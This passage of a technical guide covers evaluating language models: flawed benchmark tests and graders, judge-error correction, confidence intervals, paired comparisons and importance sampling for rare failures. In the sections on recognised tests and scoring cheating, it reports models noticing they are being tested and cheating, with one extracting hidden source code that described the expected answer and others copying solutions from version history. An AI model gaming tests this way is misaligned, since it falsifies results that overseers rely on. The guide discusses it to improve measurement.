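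| Questions | GPT-4.1 failed | DeepSeek-V3.2 failed |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,047 | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| The roughly 700 found on the other two targets | 38% | 47% |

GPT-4.1 looks worse on the full set but better on the questions that the search didn't select against it. The second comparison is fairer, though the grader was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured answers from its own family. Pooling therefore works only if the team leaves out each model's own failures, which makes the set smaller. Even then, weaknesses that the targets share still affect the results. Failures found on the strongest OpenAI model recurred on the two weaker ones 51% to 54% of the time, while only 17% to 20% of the weaker models' failures recurred on the strongest. Keeping only the 124 questions that all five models failed wouldn't help rank them, since each would score zero.

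Search results, like those of any stress-test suite, don't show how often a model fails in use, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. The number of failures found is also a poor guide to how models compare. Kimi K3 had 87 failures in the *ProbeAgent* searches, the fifth highest total among 22 combinations of model and harness. But when Huang and colleagues ran the combinations on identical tasks, it had the lowest failure rate (22.2%), with only 18 trials per combination.

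To measure the failure rate, the team has to take a separate sample that the search did not influence. In the refund example, it would draw real refund requests that mention both dates and grade the assistant's answers. If one request in 500 mentions both, the team has to look through about 10,000 to find 20. Even rarer failures call for methods that keep track of probability during the search.

The third problem is that a search may return hundreds of copies of one fault, as the "invisible" questions did. Filters can discard new questions that are too similar to old ones, and *ProEval* (2026) reports measures of diversity beside the failure rate. One common measure is entropy:

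H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of failures of kind i. Suppose that 78 of 100 failures have the same cause and the other 22 each have a different one. There are 23 kinds, but eᴴ is only 3.3, so the collection is about as varied as one with three or four equally common kinds.

This measure depends on how the team defines a kind of failure. Khairy and colleagues removed questions with similar wording, yet three of their eight error categories accounted for 60% of the failures. In *ProbeAgent*, the same 961 failures formed 505 groups under the full method and only 23 when the researchers dropped a rule that keeps groups compact. A team should settle on one grouping rule before comparing two searches, and have someone read a few failures from each large group.

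Finally, a search may produce contrived inputs that no customer would send. Some teams try to prevent this while the inputs are being written; according to *Dynatask* (2022), one group that used Dynabench added instructions encouraging writers to produce natural and varied examples. Others rate the inputs afterwards. In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours itself when asked to judge impartially, Gupta and colleagues removed conversations that the judge had rated as unrealistic or invalid, or in which the model seemed to recognise a test. The measured bias rose slightly, so contrived scenarios had not caused it.

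Realism ratings can also mislead, because a request can sound natural and still never occur, and a rater may reject the rambling or half-finished messages that real customers send. Shortened messages tend to look artificial even when they expose a fault that affects ordinary ones. The team should therefore judge realism on the new messages written to test the hypothesis, and ask support staff whether they have seen similar requests.

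## Checking that tests and graders are right

A search that keeps only the tests a model fails can raise the share of faulty tests in a suite. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate tests are faulty and count every correct answer as a mistake, and that the model fails 10% of the other 950. The search then keeps 145 tests, and about a third of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the candidates.

In a fixed suite, faulty tests also cause a larger share of recorded failures as models improve. Suppose 5% of the tests are faulty and a model fails all of them. If it also fails 40% of the sound tests, the faulty ones cause 12% of its recorded failures. If it fails only 2% of the sound tests, they cause 72%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found this pattern in older, mostly easy test sets, where mislabelled or badly written questions usually caused most of the recorded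 errors.

### Audits of well-known test sets

The error rate from an audit depends on which tests the auditors examined. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects, and a model's code has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on engineers' review of the 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of these problems (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. That is 16.4% of the full set, and the share could be higher because the audit skipped the other 362 problems.

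In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features missing from the description. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem in 2024, before OpenAI chose the 500.

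OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). From these counts, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks is 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, which can raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. Others have descriptions that leave out a requirement, which can lower scores unless a model guesses or remembers it.

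Experts wrote and reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. After reviewing a random sample a second time, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the June update, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The reviews may have counted different kinds of error, but the first estimate was clearly far too low.

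Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, separated faulty questions from faulty grading. In four sets of physics questions, experts checked all 250 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They blamed the question or its reference answer in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 12. One rule-based grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

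The model's share of 5% probably understates its genuine mistakes. A model tends to fail a faulty question every time, but it may solve a hard, sound question on one attempt out of several. Selecting only questions that the model always failed therefore favours faulty ones. The experts also blamed the question whenever it was flawed, even if the model's answer would have been wrong anyway.

The same selection affects the corrected scores. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of the 116 that remained. Removing any 86 questions that the model always failed would have raised it to about 82%, so the evidence that the removed questions were faulty is the experts' judgement, not the higher score. CMT-Benchmark, a set on condensed matter theory, allows a fairer comparison because experts audited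 all 50 questions and removed only one. They repaired 29, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. A team that audits its own suite should also check a random sample of the tests that the model passed.

### Five checks for every test

A test should pass all of these checks before it enters the suite. The table applies them to the shortened refund request from the search example. The customer renewed on 5 February, has 30 days from renewal to ask for a refund, and writes on 20 February.

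| Check | Refund request | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The edit preserves the answer | The latest renewal is still 15 days ago | A cut that changed the answer |
| Qualified people can solve the test | Support staff answer from the message and the refund rule alone | Missing information |
| Independent annotators agree | Two of them both answer yes | A rule with two readings |
| Known-good answers pass | "Yes" and "Yes, until 7 March" | Grading that is too strict |
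| Known-bad answers fail | "No, you signed up 46 days ago" and an empty reply | Grading that is too lenient |

People checking a test should solve it before they see the reference answer, because reading the test is not enough to find every fault. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician reviewed 4,428 competition problems twice, which led to edits in 647 of them. The mathematician also tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary grading. One asked for the perimeter of a missing figure. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and the grader marked this as wrong. After this cleaning, two mathematicians examined 100 graded answers more closely and still found a faulty problem or reference answer in 14 cases. Some of the ambiguities became clear only when someone tried to solve the problem.

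Agreement between annotators can look better than it is. If two reviewers each approve 90% of tests at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these reviewers agree on 90% of the tests, κ is only 0.44. Both reviewers can make the same mistake even when κ is high, so the suite also needs known-good and known-bad answers. For deliberately ambiguous requests, the annotators should agree on the list of readings but needn't agree on which is most likely.

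Language models can do the first round of checking, as they did for Golsefid's edited arithmetic problems, but they shouldn't make the final decision. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers were more likely than the AI agents to call a task broken, and they more often noticed tests that checked too little.

A team can often repair a faulty test without making it easier. One physics question asked for an energy without stating which of two conventions to use, and the conventions gave answers that differed by a factor of four. An expert specified the convention in the question and left the calculation unchanged. Such maintenance is normal even for carefully built suites. In January, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its software suite and updated another 53.

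### Tests without a gold answer

When a gold answer is impractical to get, a test can compare outputs on related inputs, as CheckList's invariance and directional tests do. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The expected relation between outputs can also be arithmetic. If an assistant reports how many tickets a company closed in January, February, March and the whole quarter, the monthly numbers should add up to the quarterly total.

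When a test checks a relation between answers, that relation needs checking as carefully as a gold answer would. For example, the number of customers who wrote in each month may not add up to the quarterly figure, because someone who wrote in both January and March counts only once for the quarter.

When two inputs have the same correct answer and the outputs disagree, at least one output is wrong. If a share D of such pairs disagree, the average error rate is at least D/2. Suppose a model gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently for each wording. Then 18% of the pairs disagree, which gives a lower bound of 9%. But if the model gets the same questions wrong under both wordings, no pair disagrees and the bound is zero, even though the error rate is still 10%, so a suite also needs some tests with gold answers. The team should also run identical inputs twice, since random variation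 alone can make two outputs differ.

### Measuring a grading model's mistakes

When a language model grades the answers, its mistakes affect the measured failure rate. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. To measure both, people label a set of answers without seeing the model's grades. If they label only the answers it flagged, the set contains none of the failures it missed, and its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

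If θ is the true failure rate, the grader flags a share

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

of all answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6% of 10,000 answers. The corrected failure rate is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. Of the 600 flagged answers, about 106 are real failures and 494 are false alarms. With this grader, the share of answers flagged overstates the true failure rate when that rate is below one third and understates it when it is above.

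The corrected figure is very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity were 94%, the estimate would be zero, and at 96% it would be 2.3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the interval. (They count a correct answer as the positive result, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their formulas.) Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the standard error is approximately

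√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1),

where n is the number of graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and failed answers that people labelled. With 200 of each, the standard error in the example is 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Nearly all of it comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then spending the remaining labels where they will shorten the interval most. Here that means labelling many more correct answers.

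For rare failures, it is usually better to have people read every flagged answer. If they read all 600 and confirm 106 failures, the team only has to correct for the failures that the grader missed. Since the grader catches 90% of failures, the corrected total is 106/0.9, or about 118, which is 1.2% of the 10,000. The standard error falls to about 0.1 points.

Published calibrations of AI graders can use few examples. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers' reports on the same paper were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%. That range would be narrow enough to estimate how often a common problem occurs,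 but too wide to measure a failure rate of 1%.

The grader's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. Suppose an old and a new model both fail 2% of the time, but the new one writes longer answers. The grader's specificity is 95% on the old model's answers and 93% on the new model's. If the team corrects both results with the old model's rates, the new model appears to fail 4.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the old one.

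Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem in real data. For one grader of biology answers, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses) was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for two models led to the wrong conclusion, with high confidence, that the worse one was better. A team comparing models should therefore label answers from each of them.

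A grader's accuracy can also depend on how hard the problems are. When Ballon and colleagues replaced an older grader with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place among five models. On the hardest problems, the older grader scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another 4 points higher. Mathematicians checked a sample of the disagreements and, excluding faulty problems, found the older grader wrong in 96.4% of them. A grader that works well on ordinary requests may fail on the slices a stress-test suite is meant to measure, so the team should calibrate it separately on those slices.

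### Contamination and recognised tests

A model may pass a test because the question or its solution was in its training data. To check for this in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone.

Contamination can hide the faults in a test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Such recall proves that the model had seen the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

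A product team can reduce the risk by keeping its suite private and by checking whether the model's provider is allowed to train on the inputs it receives. It can also write new versions of old tests and compare the results. A much higher score on the old versions suggests memorisation if the new ones are no harder. GSM-Symbolic did not fully meet this condition, because some of its new versions used larger numbers, which made them harder.

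Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. While solving the problem with the unstated parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. To make tests harder to recognise, a team can run them through the same software as real requests and avoid obvious signs such as placeholder names. It can also report separate results for runs in which the model mentions being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

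### Deciding how to score cheating

A model that can't pass a test honestly, or finds an easier way, may exploit a fault in the test environment. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

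| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

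When deciding whether to release a model, the team should count cheating as failure, because a customer who asked for working code wouldn't get it. The team should write this rule down before it runs the tests, state in each task what the model may use, and report the number of cheating attempts beside the score. If a model passes 70 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 10, its score is 70%. Counting the cheating as success would make it 80%, and leaving those tasks out would make it 78%.

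The team should also close the loopholes it finds and rerun the affected tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' version history. Deleting the later history from the test environment would remove that shortcut, and rerunning the tasks would show whether the models can solve them without it.

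## Sample sizes, scores and comparisons

Even with sound tests and graders, a score depends partly on chance. Another 300 equally good tests would give a slightly different result, and running the same tests again might too.

### Error bars for a single score

If a model fails a share p of n independent tests, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed failure rate. With 60 failures in 300 tests, the failure rate is 20% ± 4.5 percentage points. Halving the margin would take 1,200 tests.

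Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that it usually makes error bars far too small when a test set is small. How much this matters depends on the failure rate. One alternative is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

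For 60 failures in 300 tests, the simple method gives 15.5% to 24.5% and the Wilson interval gives 15.9% to 24.9%, so either will do. For 3 failures, the simple method gives −0.1% to 2.1%, which includes impossible values, while the Wilson interval gives 0.3% to 2.9%. For no failures, the simple interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model can never fail.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods on simulated and real results from small test sets. He recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results. For sets of fewer than 100 items, he advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, because most of them were too narrow.

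When a model passes every test, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. No failures in 300 tests therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 tests without a failure, so even lower rates usually require other methods.

### From a suite score to a failure rate in use

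If a suite gives the four slices of the traffic example equal weight, the model fails 18.9% of the tests, although it fails only 2.35% of real requests. To estimate the second figure from the suite, the team weights each slice's measured failure rate, r(k), by its share of traffic, P(k). The standard error of the result is

√(Σ P(k)² · r(k)(1 − r(k))/n(k)),

where n(k) is the number of tests in slice k. With 300 tests in each slice, the standard error is about 0.4 points and the interval runs from roughly 1.6% to 3.1%. Ordinary requests contribute 87% of the variance because they make up 90% of the traffic, so adding tests of rare API use would barely narrow the interval. The interval is also only approximate, since the team can expect just one or two failures among 300 ordinary tests.

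Reweighting is valid only if the tests in each slice represent the real requests in that slice, for example when the team draws them at random from its logs. If the ambiguous tests came from a search for failures, and the model fails 45% of them rather than 15%, the reweighted estimate rises to 4.15%. Using the correct traffic shares doesn't remove this error.

The way tests are chosen can bias a score. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) simulated evaluations that first picked a few of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified, each with equal probability, and then drew 40 tasks from them. The average score was 3 to 4 points lower than the score on all 500 tasks, because the projects differ in size and difficulty. Reweighting the results by task difficulty removed most of this bias.

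### Comparing two models

A team often wants to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one. If each model gets its own set of tests, the number needed per model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% takes about 900 tests per model.

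Using the same tests for both models takes far fewer. Suppose they get these results on 300 tests:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 230 | 10 |
| Old model fails | 25 | 35 |

The failure rate falls from 20% to 15%. McNemar's test uses only the 35 tests whose result changed, since the others don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models on Yiddish, treats the changes as tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 25 fixes to 10 new failures then has a probability of about 0.02. If the team treated the results as two independent samples, the p-value would be 0.11.

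The team should also report the size of the improvement. For paired results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds 1 to each count of changed results and 2 to the number of tests before calculating the standard error. Here it puts the improvement between 1.1 and 8.9 points.

The power of a paired test depends on how often the two models disagree. If they disagree on a share d of n tests, the smallest difference that the team has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8√(d/n). In the example, this is 5.5 points, so having the same chance of detecting a 5-point fall would take about 370 tests.

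*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* shows why a non-significant result doesn't prove that two models are equal. The 2026 paper compared two versions of a system on 200 questions about videos. One version was right on 18 questions that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on 17. The versions look equal, but the comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points.

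Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the same standard of 80% power to 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. In 11 of them, including all seven with differences of 2 points or less, the test set was too small for the difference it showed. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking a sample size from a calculator for independent samples and reducing it to allow for pairing. With three of the five tools and formulas he checked, this gives about half the number of tests needed, as in one example where it gave 515 instead of 1,028.

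In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, a biased grading model was most likely to create a false difference when its agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, often described as almost perfect. A likely reason is that little random noise is left to hide a small, consistent bias.

Arawjo corrects for this with prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a random sample to estimate the grader's bias. For example, if the grader fails 12% of all answers, but in the sample it fails 11% and people fail 15%, the simplest version of the method adds the 4-point difference to 12%, giving a corrected failure rate of 16%.

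### Running each test more than once

Part of the uncertainty in a score comes from the choice of tests, and part from the model giving different answers to the same test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. If the team runs each of n tests K times, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance of the true pass rates across tests and W is the average variance between runs of the same test. Extra runs reduce only the second part. In an example from Miller, the tests' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes W twice as large as V. Two runs per test then reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

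Repeated runs help more when the comparison is paired, because the same tests tend to be hard for different models and much of the data noise cancels out. On the 164 tasks in HumanEval, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the team treats their scores as independent. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

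The team should average the scores from each test's runs before calculating the standard error. Treating 300 tests with ten runs each as 3,000 independent tests would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Random variation also affects lists of fixed and newly broken tests. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 40 tests, a second run of the same model will appear to fix about 10 of them and break another 10. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model to measure how much change to expect by chance. McNemar's test allows for these random changes, but the team should rerun each newly broken test before calling it a regression.

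### Many variants of one seed

Ten variants of one problem carry less information than ten separate problems, because a model that fails one variant will often fail the others. If each seed has m variants, and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same seed, the variance of the score is multiplied by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu estimated the correlation ρ at 0.74 for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic. With ten variants per seed, the design effect is 7.7, so 300 tests made from 30 seeds are about as precise as 39 independent tests. The margin of error widens from ±4.5 points to ±12.5.

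In Qiu's experiment, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template. When the problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score just 51% of the time. (The increase is larger than the formula predicts because 100 templates were a large part of the 250 available, which made the first figure unusually small.)

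One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole seeds with all their variants, but this works poorly when there are few seeds. With ten templates, Qiu's intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary interval with a value of ρ from separate pilot data raised this to 93%. The best solution is to write more seeds, since going from five variants per template to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

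The correlation can be much weaker in other suites. It was typically about 0.04 for tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified. But even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Kotawala examined two models that differed by 6.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that difference, but allowing for correlation within subjects raised the number to 13,621. The difference was concentrated in certain subjects, so a different choice of subjects could have changed it considerably.

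### Summaries that rank models differently

The best model can depend on how the team summarises the results. This table gives failure rates for two invented models, so lower is better:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 2% | 5% |
| Ambiguous requests | 12% | 32% |
| Degraded screenshots | 20% | 18% |
| Rare API use | 42% | 33% |
| Mean of the four slices | 19% | 22% |
| Weighted by traffic | 3.5% | 7.3% |
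| Worst slice | 42% | 33% |
| Mean of the two worst slices | 31% | 32.5% |
| Tests failed at least once in five runs | 52% | 22% |

Model A has the better mean score, and weighting by traffic increases its lead because it does well on ordinary requests. But Model B's worst slice score is better than Model A's, which matters to customers who mainly use rare APIs.

The mean of the two worst slices is an example of conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share of cases (here, half of the slices). Model A does better on it because B does badly on two slices rather than one. This measure isn't useful for single pass/fail results. If two models fail 20% and 30% of their tests, the worst 10% of tests are all failures for both, so both get the same score. The team should apply it to slices or to losses that reflect how serious each failure is.

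The last row assumes that B fails the same 22% of tests on every run, while A's failures vary randomly from run to run. A customer who runs the same task every day may prefer B, since a task that works once will keep working. To estimate the chance that a test passes all of k runs, the team can run it n times and count the c passes. The estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c passes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 8 passes in 10 runs, the estimate for five successes in a row is 56/252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead would give 33%, but that method overestimates on average.

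A single figure for degraded screenshots can also hide how each model responds to severity:

| Severity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 14% |
| Medium | 15% | 18% |
| Strong | 40% | 22% |

Model B does better on average, but model A does better unless the damage is strong. The full degradation curves show this, while a collapse point would reduce each curve to a single damage level.

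A reversal of this kind occurred in Saxena and colleagues' tests of damaged images. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B lost an average of 4.4% of its visual gain, and InternVL3.5-4B lost 7.7%. But the largest loss of accuracy from any one setting was 33.9 points for Molmo2-8B and 30.5 for InternVL3.5-4B. These two losses differ by only about 30 questions out of 869, and each is the largest of 133 results, so the evidence that InternVL3.5-4B has the better worst case is weak.

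The same selection effect exaggerates the failure rate of the worst slice. If a suite has 20 slices of 75 tests each, and the true failure rate is 20% in every slice, the highest measured rate will be about 29% on average. The team should therefore quote a rate from new tests of the worst slice.

### False alarms across many slices

If a team compares two equally good models on 20 slices, and the comparisons are independent with a 5% false alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

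The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, here 20, so each slice needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/20, and reports the differences with the k smallest p-values.

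Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the team would report four slices. It would report one with Bonferroni or Holm, and three with Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for slices that deserve more tests, where one false lead does little harm. Holm is better for a claim that a particular slice has got worse.

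Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine older models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after he corrected for all 36 possible pairs, although each would have been significant without the correction. He included all 36 because the correction must count every comparison a team makes, including those it doesn't report. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so he had to treat the scores as independent. A paired analysis might have found more significant differences, which is a good reason for a team to save the result of every test as well as the totals.

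## Estimating failure rates too low to sample directly

Some failures are so serious that a team needs to know whether they affect one request in 1,000 or one in 100,000. At 10 million requests a month, the higher rate would produce 10,000 failures and the lower one 100. A team can barely distinguish these rates with 300 tests, because a model would pass all 300 about 74% of the time at the higher rate and almost always at the lower one.

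Larger samples soon become unaffordable. To estimate a failure rate p with a standard error of ε, a team needs about

n = p(1 − p)/ε²

runs. As Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate, a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes 10 million runs. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy.) Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and at any low rate, a relative error of 10% takes about that many. At one cent per run, the estimate would cost $100,000. Even showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure, by the rule of three.

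A grader's false alarms also matter more at such low rates. If it wrongly flags one correct answer in 1,000, it adds about 10,000 false alarms to those 100 failures. Estimates of very low rates are therefore most reliable for failures that a program can detect exactly, such as a wrong number or a response that never ends.

### Importance sampling

If a team knows roughly which inputs are risky, it can test them more often than they occur in use and then correct the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. A search for failures may have found these inputs, but the search alone doesn't give a failure rate.

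Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the reference distribution, and f(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The overall failure rate is

μ = Σ P(x) · f(x).

Now let Q be a second distribution, called the proposal, that favours risky inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ Q(x) · f(x) · P(x)/Q(x).

This is the average of f(x) · P(x)/Q(x) over inputs drawn from Q. The team can therefore draw n inputs from Q, run the model on each, and calculate

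estimate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the model fails on input i and 0 if it doesn't. If Q draws an input ten times as often as P would, a failure on that input counts as a tenth of a failure.

Suppose that 1% of inputs fail 10% of the time and the rest fail 0.001% of the time, so the overall rate is about 0.101%. Sampling from P takes about 98,900 runs for a relative error of 10%. If the team instead draws half of its inputs from the risky 1%, the weights are:

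| Inputs | Share under P | Share under Q | Weight of a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Other | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.001% |

To get the variance of a single draw, we multiply each group's share under Q by its failure rate and the square of its weight, add the two results, and subtract μ². This gives 0.0000386. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes 0.0000386/(0.1 × 0.00101)², or about 3,800 runs, 26 times fewer than with direct sampling.

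The error bars will usually be too narrow. About 1,900 of the draws come from the other inputs, and there is a 98% chance that none of them fails. In that case, the estimated relative error is about 7%. In the remaining 2% of cases, a single failure with a weight of 1.98 raises the estimate by about half.

### Learning where failures concentrate

The best proposal would draw each input in proportion to P(x) · f(x), but calculating it requires the failure rates the team is trying to find. Kim and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the proposal as failures occur. They tested three small models on nine arithmetic templates based on GSM-Symbolic. Each template had about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers.

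The method begins with a proposal in which every name and number is equally likely. After each batch of problems, it calculates how often each value occurs among the failures, weighting every failure by P(x)/Q(x), and moves the proposal a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. After ten rounds, the researchers mixed the result with 10% to 50% of ordinary draws from P. With 10% from P, Q(x) is never less than a tenth of P(x), so no failure's weight can exceed 10.

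This works only if failures are concentrated, and in many cases they were. In one template, the task is to find the amount of sugar given the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct made 86% of its mistakes on this template when the number for water was 1, for example by converting cups to teaspoons unnecessarily. On another template, gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its mistakes when one fraction was 2/7. On a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its mistakes when an area was 35, and in one example it got 35 × 43 wrong.

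Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling to get equally narrow confidence intervals. The next-best combination of model and template needed 17 times fewer, and some combinations saved nothing. On one template where Gemini's mistakes were more evenly spread and its failure rate was 2.6%, the saving was never more than about 20%.

The largest saving also depended on majority voting. The researchers had each model answer a problem several times and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong, which filters out random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. The 156-fold saving came with 16 answers per problem. With eight answers the saving was 2.75-fold, and with four it was only 6%. The method will probably save little when testing a product that shows users the model's first answer, unless the same inputs fail nearly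 every time.

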